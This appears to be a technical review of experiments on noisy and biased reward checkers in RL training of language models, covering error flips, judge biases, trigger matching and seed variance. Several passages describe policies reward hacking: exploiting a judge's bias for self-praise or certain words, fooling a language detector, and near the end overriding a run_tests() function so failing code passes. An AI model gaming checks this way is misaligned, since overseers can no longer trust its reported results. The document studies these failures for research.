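A perfect checker has a J of 1, and one that guesses has a J of 0. A checker that is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one has a negative J. Cai and colleagues show that the expected training reward for a response with clean reward r is the false accept rate plus J·r. If the experimenter flips each of a perfect checker's verdicts with probability p, J = 1 − 2p.

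Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, claim that the sign of J decides whether training succeeds and that its size affects only the speed. In the simplest version of their argument, a policy gives a wrong answer to a prompt with probability w. The average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Training then changes w at the rate

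dw/dt = −η·(J/σ)·w²·(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate. Every other factor is positive, so J alone determines the direction. If J is above zero, w falls towards 0, however weak the signal. If J is below zero, w rises towards 1.

To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with GRPO, using 8 rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. They flipped each verdict independently and trained the model five times at each setting, for 1,410 steps (two passes through the data) per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems.

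| J | False accept rate | False reject rate | Solved after training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The results support the claim about direction. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly severe for such a weak signal, and part of it may come from truncation. The software gives unfinished answers a reward of zero, so if a failing policy writes longer answers, the false reject rate rises and J falls further.

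The claim that J affects only speed remains untested, because the noisy arms were still improving when training stopped. Rad and colleagues leave open whether those arms would have caught up with the clean arm. Their analysis also limits the claim to training without a KL penalty. With a penalty, the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, so a smaller J gives a worse end point however long training lasts.

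J does not fully determine speed either. Of the two arms with J = 0.3, the one with false rejects improved faster. Rad and colleagues relate this difference to their results on late training, but those results predict the opposite. The standard deviation of the reward, σ, explains it better. At the starting success rate, the checker with false rejects rewards few responses, so σ is about 0.19 and J/σ is 1.56. The checker with false accepts rewards most responses, so σ is about 0.44 and J/σ is 0.68. The initial J/σ is still only a rough guide, because the arm with J = 0.7 has about the same value as the arm with false rejects but improved more than both of these arms. In groups of 8, the checker with false rejects would often reward no responses, and the policy would learn nothing from those groups.

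Some models also tolerate flips much better than others. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped for 40% of questions, and 75.85% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a flip rate of 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. J also doesn't measure whether a policy can learn to cause the errors.

### Four ways to flip the same share of verdicts

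Plesner and colleagues varied which verdicts flip together. Each of their Python problems has three unit tests, and the policy writes 16 programs per problem, so a group produces a grid of 48 results. They flipped results singly, by program (all three results for one program), by test (one test's results for all 16 programs), or across the whole grid. At p = 0.10, the final scores on the unflipped tests were:

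| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | Seeds | GLM4 9B | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.884 | 4 | 0.884 | 3 |
| Single results | 0.852 | 2 | 0.864 | 1 |
| All results for one program | 0.863 | 2 | 0.835 | 1 |
| One test for all programs | 0.881 | 2 | 0.869 | 1 |
| The whole group | 0.883 | 6 | 0.895 | 3 |

Flips shared by all 16 programs did less damage than flips applied to each program separately. The pattern appears in both models, but most cells have only one or two runs, partly because each run took about 64 GPU-hours.

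Arithmetic explains why whole-group flips are mild. A flip changes each reward r to 1 − r, which reverses every difference from the mean and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The advantages A become −A. This happens with probability p, so the expected advantage is

(1 − p)·A + p·(−A) = (1 − 2p)·A

At p = 0.2, the average signal keeps its direction and 60% of its size. If all the programs in a group are equally good, a whole-group flip leaves them tied, so the policy learns nothing false from it.

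Separate flips have the same effect on the expected reward of each program but can create differences between equally good programs. Suppose all four programs in a group are correct and one of their rewards is flipped. The rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the advantages are −1.73, 0.58, 0.58 and 0.58, so the update pushes the policy away from a correct program. In a group of 16 correct programs, each with a 10% chance of a flip, such false differences appear about 81% of the time.

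The (1 − 2p) rule describes only the average update before clipping. Clipping and the optimiser then change the updates, so learning need not slow down by the same factor. The rule also fails in groups where some programs lack a proper code block, because the flips do not affect the penalty for lacking one.

The effect of whole-group errors also depends on how the software draws them. In another experiment, Plesner and colleagues used one random draw to decide whether failures become passes and another to decide whether passes become failures. With both rates at 20%, the group keeps its correct ordering 64% of the time, reverses it 4% of the time, and receives identical rewards the remaining 32%. With a single draw at 20%, the ordering is correct 80% of the time and reversed 20%. The average signal is 0.6 of the clean one in both cases, but the single draw reverses the ordering five times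 as often. Swapping the false accept and false reject rates does not change the probabilities in the two-draw version. The 25 combinations that Plesner and colleagues tried, all with the same seed, therefore cannot show which kind of error does more harm.

### A small loss is not proof of tolerance

Plesner and colleagues repeated the whole-group flips at rates up to 50% in 37 runs of Qwen3 8B. They averaged each run's scores at steps 239 and 259 to avoid picking its best checkpoint. The intervals below are 95% confidence intervals for the difference from the clean arm.

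| Flip rate | Seeds | Late score | Difference (points) | Interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | – | – |
| 5% | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 15% | 4 | 0.885 | −0.5 | −2.7 to +1.7 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 25% | 4 | 0.876 | −1.4 | −3.5 to +0.8 |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
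| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

When 20% or 30% of verdicts are wrong, the average losses are small and the intervals include zero. This does not show that this kind of training tolerates those error rates, since an interval may include zero simply because there were too few runs. At 50%, the average score fell by more than half, but the four runs differed so much that the interval still includes zero and this test cannot rule out chance.

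Showing tolerance requires a different test. Researchers first choose the largest loss they would accept, such as 1 point, and then check that every loss in the interval is smaller than that. At a flip rate of 20%, the interval extends to a loss of 2.9 points, so the experiment does not establish a 1-point tolerance. Plesner and colleagues say this and add that they set no such limit in advance. Their intervals also cover only variation between training seeds. All the runs used the same 90 validation problems, and a different set might give different losses.

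The apparent threshold also depends on the measure. When Plesner and colleagues compared each run's best score, the losses at 25% and 30% were statistically significant before correction for multiple tests. At 40%, the share of problems solved on the first attempt fell from 0.814 to 0.756, while the share solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed at 0.894.

The same J can go with very different losses of improvement in different studies, so a flip rate that one study found harmless may do serious damage in another. At a flip rate of 40%, where J is 0.2, Plesner and colleagues' model kept about 79% of the improvement that clean training produced. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, two arms kept only 40% and 23%, though their J was higher, at 0.3. Plesner and colleagues flipped verdicts for whole groups and trained on each of 374 problems about 33 times, with new flips each time, so errors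 on one pass could cancel those on another. Rad and colleagues flipped verdicts separately and made only two passes. Part of the improvement in Plesner and colleagues' experiment may also come from learning to finish answers and format the code, which the flips barely affected.

### Designing a sweep

A sweep trains the same model at several intensities of one error. One intensity should be zero, and that arm should run the same software as the others, including the trigger detector. For example, Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty at three strengths, including zero. For random flips, an arm at p = 0.5 is also useful because it shows how much the model improves when the verdicts carry no information.

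Evenly spaced values of α can waste most of the runs. For a trigger that starts at 1%, with β = 0.1, the KL formula predicts:

| Even steps in α | Expected trigger rate | Steps spaced by effect | Expected trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 11% | 0.24 | 10% |
| 0.50 | 60% | 0.40 | 36% |
| 0.75 | 95% | 0.52 | 65% |
| 1.00 | 99.6% | 0.68 | 90% |

The even steps put two of the five arms near the maximum, where they can hardly differ. The α for a target rate is β times the log-odds of the target minus the log-odds of the starting rate, with the subtraction done first. If the run has no KL penalty or divides by the standard deviation, this value is only a starting point for a pilot.

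For whole-group flips, Plesner and colleagues' results suggest putting more levels between 30% and 50%, where most of the loss occurs. Separate flips need lower levels, since 10% already caused a loss of between 2 and 5 points.

The pilot should briefly train the weakest and strongest non-zero levels on prompts that the main experiment does not use. If the trigger rate at the strongest level is the same as in the zero arm, the sweep is at its floor. If the policy never produces the trigger, raising α further will not help, and the experimenters need another trigger or starting model. If even the weakest level takes the trigger rate close to 100%, the sweep is at its ceiling. Wang's three coefficients were at such a ceiling, because all of them caused a collapse. A sweep confined to that range would wrongly suggest that intensity doesn't matter, because it would miss the range where it does.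 After the pilot has set the levels, the main experiment should use new seeds.

Experimenters should also report how much of the variation in reward within each group actually came from the error. *CorrGRPO* (2026) uses the fact that the variance of a total reward is the sum of its components' variances and covariances. For a bonus, this means

Var(r) = Var(r_clean) + α²·Var(b) + 2α·Cov(r_clean, b)

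If we assign half of the covariance term to each component, the share due to the error is

[α²·Var(b) + α·Cov(r_clean, b)] / Var(r)

In the group of four right and wrong answers above, this share is 1% at α = 0.1, 20% at α = 0.5, 50% at α = 1 and 80% at α = 2. In a tied group, it is 100% at any positive α.

The share can also exceed 100%. For example, if the clean scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 and the worst response gets a bonus of 0.5, the error's share is about 130% and the clean score's is about −30%. The negative share means that responses with higher clean scores tend to earn lower training rewards in this group. Because of such cases, it is better to report the three terms of the variance as well as the share.

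Computing these figures takes almost no extra computation, since the software already has both parts of the reward. Wang notes that such a monitor was possible but logged only batch averages, so we cannot tell directly from the experiments how much of the spread came from the bonus and how much from the penalty for invalid actions. The figures need to be logged throughout training because the error's average share changes. It is low while the trigger is rare, since b does not vary within most groups. It rises as the trigger spreads, then falls to zero once every response contains it. A low share late in training can therefore mean either that the policy rarely produces the trigger or that it almost always does, and the trigger rate is needed to distinguish the two cases.

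## Comparing different kinds of error on equal terms

A sweep shows how a policy responds as one error gets stronger, but not which of two different errors is worse, because different errors have no common scale. Suppose one arm adds a bonus of 0.5 for using a certain word and another adds 0.5 for setting out the answer in three titled parts. If the starting model uses the word in 20% of its responses and the layout in 1%, about 83% of groups of 8 responses will contain the word at first, but only about 8% will contain the layout. Despite the equal bonuses, the first policy starts with about ten times as many groups to learn from. If the word spreads first, the reason may be its higher starting frequency rather than any difference between words and formats.

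### Four matching rules

Experimenters can match the arms on several quantities, and each choice leaves something unequal.

| Arms matched on | What becomes equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus size α | The payment for one response with the trigger | How often the policy earns the payment |
| Starting error rate | The share of wrong verdicts before training | Whether the policy can learn to cause or avoid the errors |
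| Starting trigger rate | The number of early rollouts with the trigger | Whether those rollouts are good answers, and how easily the policy can write more of them |
| Share of reward variance | The weight of the error in the first updates | The size of the bonus, and the weight of the error later in training |

Matching on the starting error rate works only for checkers that accept or reject answers, because a reward bonus produces no wrong verdicts to count. Even among these checkers, one that accepts any answer containing a certain word can have the same starting false-accept rate as one that accepts wrong answers at random, yet the policy can learn to exploit only the first. Matching on Youden's J has the same weakness.

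Matching on variance seems fairer because it accounts for how rare the trigger is, but the match fails if trigger rates change. In the example above, suppose the clean scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.2 and neither trigger is related to quality. A bonus of 0.5 then produces 50% of the reward variance in the word arm and about 6% in the layout arm. Raising the layout's share to 50% requires a bonus of about 2.0. If the layout later spreads to 20% of responses, that larger bonus produces 94% of the variance, compared with 50% for the word's bonus at the same trigger rate.

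Experimenters can match starting trigger rates by choosing both triggers from a large pool of candidates, or by broadening the rarer one, for example by rewarding any layout with titled parts. They could also fine-tune the starting model to use the rarer trigger more often, as Clay and colleagues did with their film quotation, but then both arms would have to start from the fine-tuned model.

### Four biases with the same bonus

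The self-praise bonus was one of four that Wang and colleagues compared in CHERRL, their "Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL". They set all four bonuses to the same size, with α at 0.5. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model called Qwen3-4B, trained on either HealthBench (medical questions) or VerInstruct (instructions with checkable constraints). The clean judge was Qwen3.5-27B. The biased judge was the same model with a different prompt, and it decided only whether a response had earned the bonus.

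The lexical bias rewarded certain words, such as a closing "feel free" on HealthBench and words related to "empower" on VerInstruct. The tone bias rewarded polite or reassuring closing phrases, and the format bias rewarded a three-part structure.

To find when hacking began, Wang and colleagues tracked two quantities at every step: the average gap between the training reward and the clean score, and the share of high-scoring responses (training reward of at least 0.99) that contained the trigger, according to fixed text-matching rules. They averaged each quantity over five steps and defined the onset as the first step at which both averages passed their thresholds. They combined three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%), and their main result is the most common onset step across the 12 pairs.

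| Dataset | Bias | Onset (step) | Range over the 12 pairs | Odds ratio | Loss against clean arm (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 | 4.2 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 | 3.0 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 | 6.0 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 | 6.0 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 | 11.3 |
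| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 | 9.6 |
| HealthBench | Format | none | – | – | – |
| VerInstruct | Tone | none | – | – | – |

The losses are on the HealthBench benchmark for the models trained on HealthBench, and on IFBench for those trained on VerInstruct.

With the same bonus, the policy began exploiting the bias between step 68 and step 478 in six of the eight settings, and never exploited it in the other two. Wang and colleagues had grouped lexical and format biases as superficial, and tone and self-praise as biases that change the meaning of a response. This grouping doesn't predict when exploitation begins, since tone had the earliest onset and self-praise the latest.

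On both datasets, self-praise took the longest to appear but reduced quality the most. Ranking these biases by onset alone would therefore put the most damaging one last.

### Two explanations for the differences

Wang and colleagues separate how soon a policy discovers a bias from how fast it exploits the bias afterwards. They explain discovery by the link between the trigger and good answers, which they measure with an odds ratio:

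OR = [P(trigger | good) / P(no trigger | good)] / [P(trigger | poor) / P(no trigger | poor)]

A response counts as good if its clean score is above 0.5. If the trigger appears in 10% of good responses and 20% of poor ones, the odds ratio is (0.1/0.9)/(0.2/0.8) = 0.44. A ratio below 1 means the trigger is more common in poor responses. The policy then has to move away from good answers to collect the bonus, which should delay the onset. In the table, the two self-praise runs have the lowest ratios and the latest onsets.

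After onset, use of the trigger grew by at least 40% over the next 100 steps in every hacked run except format on VerInstruct. Wang and colleagues attribute the speed of exploitation to how easily the model can produce the pattern. They asked the untrained model to produce each pattern, with 300 trials per bias. It succeeded in 100% of trials for the lexical bias, 98.67% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for format.

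The low success rate for format is clearly not due to chance, since the margin of error with 300 trials is about 5 points. But the explanation accounts for only one slow run with one low success rate. Testing it would require several patterns that are hard for the model to produce.

### How much six runs can support

For the six hacked runs, the rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time. Much of the correlation comes from the two self-praise runs, which share a bias and so are not really independent. Without them it is −0.4, which is very weak evidence from only four runs.

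Wang and colleagues report only one training run per setting, though they repeated the trials of their automated hacking detectors. The ranges in the table show how the onset depends on the thresholds, but don't measure how much it would vary with another training seed.

The odds ratios also come from the first 60 steps of the biased runs, when the bonus was already changing the policy. In the tone run, the onset came only eight steps later. Measuring the ratio on the starting model would avoid this problem. The two settings without hacking would be a useful test, but they have no reported odds ratios. Wang and colleagues suggest that the triggers were too rare in those settings for the policy to find them. Rarity could also explain some of the late onsets, but without the starting trigger rates we can't separate it from the link with quality.

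Their sweep of α adds two levels for two of the biases. Each percentage column gives the step at which use of the trigger reached that percentage.

| α | Lexical, HealthBench: onset | 20% | 60% | Format, VerInstruct: onset | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 133 | 139 | 168 | 316 | 171 | 311 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 93 | 111 | 301 | 171 | 311 |
| 1.0 | 70 | 80 | 100 | 262 | 169 | 312 |

The policy began exploiting the lexical bias with the smallest bonus much earlier than it began exploiting the format bias with the largest bonus. No bonus in this range would make the two onsets equal.

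The odds ratios from the sweep contradict the explanation for discovery. Wang and colleagues computed them over the first 30 and the first 60 steps at each level of α. Format had the higher ratio in five of the six comparisons, so by that explanation the policy should have discovered it sooner, but its onset came 183 to 210 steps later. The ratio also depends heavily on the window. For format at α = 0.5, it is 1.01 over the first 30 steps and 0.86 over the first 60.

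The format columns also suggest a flaw in the onset measure. A larger bonus made the onset 54 steps earlier but hardly changed when the policy reached a given level of use. Because α scales the gap between training reward and clean score, a gap of 0.08 requires 27% of responses to earn the bonus at α = 0.3, but only 8% at α = 1.0. If the gap thresholds stayed the same across the sweep, the onset would come earlier at high α even if the policy behaved identically. An onset based on the trigger rate among all rollouts avoids this problem, so it is the better measure whenever the arms have different bonuses.

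If use of the format really grew at the same pace at all three levels, the model's ability to write it probably limited that growth. The result of the request test fits this explanation.

### Faulty checkers for decimal sums

Egashira and colleagues compared a wider range of errors, on a task where the clean score could be computed exactly. Each problem was a sum of decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They set the difficulty so that both starting models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, solved roughly 20% of the problems, and clean training brought them to about 90%. They trained for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO and four rollouts per problem. No problem appeared twice, so the training rollouts also tested the policy on unseen problems.

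They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is actually correct, and systematic if it also depends on the prompt or the response.

The runs had three kinds of outcome besides normal training. In a delay, the clean score lags behind the clean arm's but ends up close to it. In a plateau, the score rises and then settles at a lower level. In a collapse, the score eventually falls. The table gives the share of attempts that solved new problems after training.

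| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | OLMo3-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects right answers that lack this marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
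| Accepts answers within 100% of the right one | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that random errors and systematic false rejects only delay training, while systematic false accepts lead to a plateau or collapse. That fits the Qwen results well. For OLMo, "delay" understates the harm, because random false rejects left it 13.5 points below the clean arm when training ended.

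The plateaus occurred because, with the tolerance rules, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Almost all rollouts then earned the same reward, which left the policy little to learn from. The policy trained on "Certainly" had become less reliable but could still do the sums. Given 16 attempts, the Qwen version solved 90.0% of problems at least once, compared with 91.0% for the clean arm.

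Starting error rates predict these outcomes poorly. In another experiment, the checker rejected every answer written in English, so at first it wrongly rejected nearly all correct answers, but this only delayed training. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector by inserting repeated English words. The "python" rule made few errors at the start but destroyed the policy's performance.

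Egashira and colleagues repeated the main comparison with three seeds, and the plateaus and collapses recurred. They found the same pattern with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. These findings, though from a single arithmetic task, are much better supported than the CHERRL results.

### Why one word did more damage than another

"Certainly" and "python" are both single words, and the checker treated them the same way, but each changed the style of the policies' responses. An answer that opens with "Certainly" can still work through the sum correctly. The responses with "python" conflicted with solving the problem, presumably because the model wrote code that it could not run.

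To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) · Σ A*(y)

The sum runs over S_t, the set of responses that contain the trigger, and A*(y) is the group advantage of response y computed from the clean reward. A positive value means responses with the trigger tend to be better than others written for the same prompt.

We can see what a given value means by assuming that every prompt has the same success rate q. In a large group, a right answer has a clean advantage of √((1 − q)/q) and a wrong one −√(q/(1 − q)). If a share s of the responses with the trigger are right, then

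C = s·√((1 − q)/q) − (1 − s)·√(q/(1 − q)) = (s − q)/√(q(1 − q))

When q = 0.2, a trigger has a conditional advantage of +0.25 if its responses are right 30% of the time and −0.25 if they are right 10% of the time.

The odds ratio in CHERRL measures a similar link but pools responses from all prompts, which can mislead. Suppose a policy solves 90% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones, and uses a phrase in 50% of responses to easy problems and 10% of responses to hard ones. Suppose also that, within each problem, using the phrase is unrelated to being right, so its conditional advantage is zero. Pooling equal numbers of responses to easy and hard problems still gives an odds ratio of 5.2. GRPO compares responses only within a group, so conditional advantage is the better predictor of what the policy will learn.

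Egashira and colleagues tested the idea on about 60 phrases of three words. They sampled 10,240 responses from the starting model and kept phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. After discarding phrases with symbols, they had 30 with a positive conditional advantage and 119 with a negative one. They trained one OLMo model for each positive phrase and for a random quarter of the negative ones, using a checker that accepted any response with that phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

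| Phrase | Link with success | Starting frequency | Final clean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | Positive | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | Positive | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | Negative | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | Negative | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Frequent phrases with a negative link led to collapse. The policy trained on "reason step by" eventually repeated its instructions without answering. Phrases with a positive link spread even when they were less common, and the clean score plateaued. Less common phrases with a negative link tended to disappear and did little harm.

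It is somewhat surprising that a rewarded phrase dies out, because a response containing it always earns the full reward and so can never have a negative advantage. The decline probably comes from updates on other responses, which strengthen ways of solving the sum that don't include the phrase.

These results come from one run per phrase, and 18 runs hit a four-hour limit before reaching the planned 300 steps. Some collapsing policies wrote very long responses, so the runs that stopped early were not a random sample. The phrases also cover a narrow range of frequencies. Even the "less common" ones appear in one response in twenty, far more often than many real exploits do at first.

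### A narrower tolerance that did worse

The tolerance rule is another case where a lower error rate did more harm. Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted range and placed all of it on one side of the right answer. The new rule accepted fewer wrong answers before training, but both models ended up worse than with the full range, especially OLMo.

Suppose the right answer is 100 and a symmetric rule accepts anything from 90 to 110. A policy that makes small mistakes in both directions then does best by aiming at 100. If the rule accepts only 100 to 110, the same policy does better by aiming at about 105. The one-sided rule therefore rewards aiming slightly too high, which fits Egashira and colleagues' explanation that the rule pushes the policy towards over- or underestimating.

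The width of the range mattered much less. Widening the symmetric tolerance from 10% to 100% cost Qwen 2.3 points and OLMo 3.5.

### The same errors with another starting model

The ranking of errors can reverse when the starting model changes. Egashira and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. It never wrote "python" during training, so the most destructive rule in the main experiment had no effect. The tolerance rules, which had only produced plateaus in the main experiment, made training collapse at every width except the smallest, 0.01%. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did not train it to improve.

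How consistently the checker makes its mistake also matters. When the "python" rule accepted wrong answers only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen policy began to collapse but recovered from around step 100. At 50%, neither policy exploited the rule. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that measure uses the clean reward, so the checker's behaviour can't change it. A simpler explanation is that responses with "python" are almost always wrong, so their average reward is about 0.8 or 0.5. A policy that learns to do the sums can eventually earn more, which isn't possible when the rule always fires because writing "python" then earns the maximum reward.

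### Evidence from 58 studies

Gupta and Joshi apply the distinction between random and systematic errors to a much larger literature. They searched for work published up to September 2026 on errors in automatic rewards for language models, and for each of 58 studies recorded the type of checker, the structure of its errors and their effect on training. They conclude that the kind of error affects training more than how often it occurs. False accepts that a policy can learn to trigger can cause plateaus or collapse, whereas random errors usually only delay progress. Systematic errors that a policy cannot trigger either reduce accuracy gradually or do little harm.

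The conclusion is plausible but may be circular. Gupta and Joshi call a false accept exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. If researchers learn this only by watching the policy exploit the error, the category just describes the outcome. To predict exploitation, they would have to measure, before training, how often the policy produces the trigger.

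The survey also contains evidence that the effect of one kind of error depends on its rate. When Zhu and Kang replaced 10% of correct labels with the model's own mistakes, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points. Replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8 points. In another study, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than its starting model, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

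Gupta and Joshi say that in the phrase experiment, the drop in performance follows conditional advantage multiplied by starting frequency. But the four phrases above don't fit on that single scale. The policy did best with "let me verify", whose product is slightly negative, and worse with products further from zero in either direction. The size of the product may indicate how much harm to expect, and its sign seems to indicate whether performance plateaus or collapses.

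The studies differ in models and training budgets, so Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction and type of effect. Their evidence is also narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. They list CHERRL among the results that come from a single seed or a single pairing of policy and judge.

### What to measure before training

The CHERRL and decimal-sum experiments suggest measuring three properties of each trigger on the starting model: how often it appears, how it correlates with success on the same prompt, and how easily the model can produce it. Measuring them requires only sampling and scoring, which takes far less compute than a training run.

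One sample of responses provides both the trigger rate and the conditional advantage. With 10,240 responses, a trigger that appears in 10% of them gives about 1,000 cases, and the margin of error for its conditional advantage is roughly 0.06. A trigger that appears in 1% of them gives about 100 cases and a margin of roughly 0.2. That is as large as the values that separated plateaus from collapses, so rare triggers need much larger samples.

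To measure ease of production, experimenters can ask the starting model for the pattern, as Wang and colleagues did. They should also compare the clean scores of the requested responses with those of ordinary responses to the same prompts, to see how quality changes when the model adds the pattern deliberately. Conditional advantage can't show this because it is only a correlation, and a phrase may be common in good answers without making them good.

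Experimenters can then choose triggers that match on these measures. If they can't find any, they should report the measurements as covariates, meaning properties that might explain a difference between the arms. The study also needs several triggers of each kind, because with only one word and one format, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of the kind of error from the effects of the covariates.

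Even with perfect matching, a fair comparison would need several triggers of each kind, because triggers of the same kind can differ enormously. For Qwen, rewarding "Certainly" and rewarding "python" led to final scores almost 64 points apart, while the scores for "Certainly" and the 10% tolerance were only 5 points apart. An experimenter who tested "python" as the only word would conclude that rewarding a word is far worse than accepting approximate answers, but would have found the two errors about equally bad with "Certainly".

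### Whether matching hides the danger

A serious objection to this matching is that an error may be dangerous because its trigger is common, easy to produce and typical of good answers. A judge that rewards polite closing phrases could corrupt a medical model within 70 steps for those reasons. If experimenters replace the phrase with one as rare as a three-part layout, they may find tone and format equally harmful, and a developer who relied on that result would underestimate the risk from tone.

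The objection is mistaken about one question, but it is right when a developer wants to know which flaw in a judge to fix first. The developer then needs the total effect of each flaw with the model and prompts they will use, and matching would remove part of that effect. The arms should therefore use natural trigger rates and error strengths measured from the real judge. In CHERRL, for example, the format bias on HealthBench would be a low priority because the policy never exploited it.

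The claim that policies exploit words more readily than formats is about whether the kind of error matters when a policy has the same opportunity to exploit each one. A comparison that doesn't match those opportunities can't test the claim, because the result may change if another model uses the layout more often. The instruction-tuned Qwen model is an example of how easily this can happen.

Matching on every property would go too far, even for the researcher's question. The starting trigger rate mostly determines the policy's opportunity to find the error, so it makes sense to equalise it. The link with success also affects how much quality the policy loses after finding the error. Matching on that link would remove part of the harm under study, so it is usually better to report the link instead.

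One extra arm can serve both purposes. In the example at the start, the common word appears in 20% of responses and the layout in 1%. The experimenters could add a rare word that also appears in 1% of responses and has a similar link with success, and pay the same bonus in all three arms. Comparing the common word with the layout answers the developer's question for this model. Comparing the rare word with the layout tests the difference in kind, because the policy initially has the same opportunity to earn the bonus from each. The gap between the two words shows how much the starting rate contributes. One example of each would still be weak evidence for a general claim, so the researcher should repeat the design with other words and layouts.

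## How many seeds, and what they can show

Even when triggers are perfectly matched, two runs of the same arm can end differently. Wang and colleagues' policy began exploiting the tone bias at step 68 and the lexical bias at step 91, but they ran each arm only once, so we can't tell whether the order would hold in a second pair of runs.

### What a training seed controls

The training seed determines the order of the prompts and the sampling of rollouts, and it may determine which subset of the data the policy trains on. Many runs also use LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole model, and some of those matrices start with random values.

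Two papers that report three seeds may have varied different things. In *DAGent* (2026), which trained research agents, the seed changed the order of the data and the starting values of the LoRA matrices. In *WinDOM* (Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small model to click on the right part of a screenshot, all three runs started from the same checkpoint, and the seed changed the optimiser's random choices, the data sampling and the rollouts. The spread across runs that share a checkpoint doesn't include variation from how that checkpoint was produced.

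Rerunning a seed may not reproduce the run, because the seed does not control the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that can depend on how many requests it handles together. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model writes. The rest of the response then differs, and the policy trains on different text.

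### Training runs, sampled answers and test problems

A final score also depends on which answers the trained model happens to sample during evaluation, and on which test problems the experimenters chose. An evaluation seed fixes only the sampled answers. With S training seeds, N problems and K answers per problem, the variance of an arm's mean score is roughly

σ²_seed/S + σ²_problem/N + σ²_answer/(S·N·K)

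where each σ is the standard deviation due to one source. If both arms answer the same problems, the middle term largely cancels when we subtract one arm's score from the other's.

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.05 between seeds and 0.3 between answers to the same problem. With 3 seeds per arm, 100 problems and 10 answers per problem, the standard error of the difference between the arms is about 0.042. Sampling ten times as many answers lowers it only to 0.041, while using four times as many seeds lowers it to 0.021.

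Li Chen and colleagues measured two of these sources separately. Their model always chose its most likely output, and three evaluations of one checkpoint on different processors each gave 278 correct out of 510. Scores from three training seeds differed by 0.4 to 0.9 points, depending on the benchmark.

Training can also add far more noise than the choice of test problems. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports a margin of error of 3.4 points for a benchmark of about 1,000 questions. When the researchers repeated one supervised fine-tuning run with two other seeds, the three scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That range of 7.7 points was larger than every data or recipe effect they had been interpreting. Small test sets can still mislead. In *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), expanding an evaluation from 36 samples to 500 changed the ranking.

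### The overwritten-tests experiment

Experiments published in December 2025 show how much seeds can matter when the outcome is reward hacking. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems, with a loophole like one of those in *SimHack*. A function called run_tests() checked each solution, and the prompt mentioned only its name. If the policy's code defined its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real one. A response earned 3 points for passing the check and 0.5 for proper formatting. The researchers counted a response as a hack if its code passed the policy's own run_tests() but failed the true tests.

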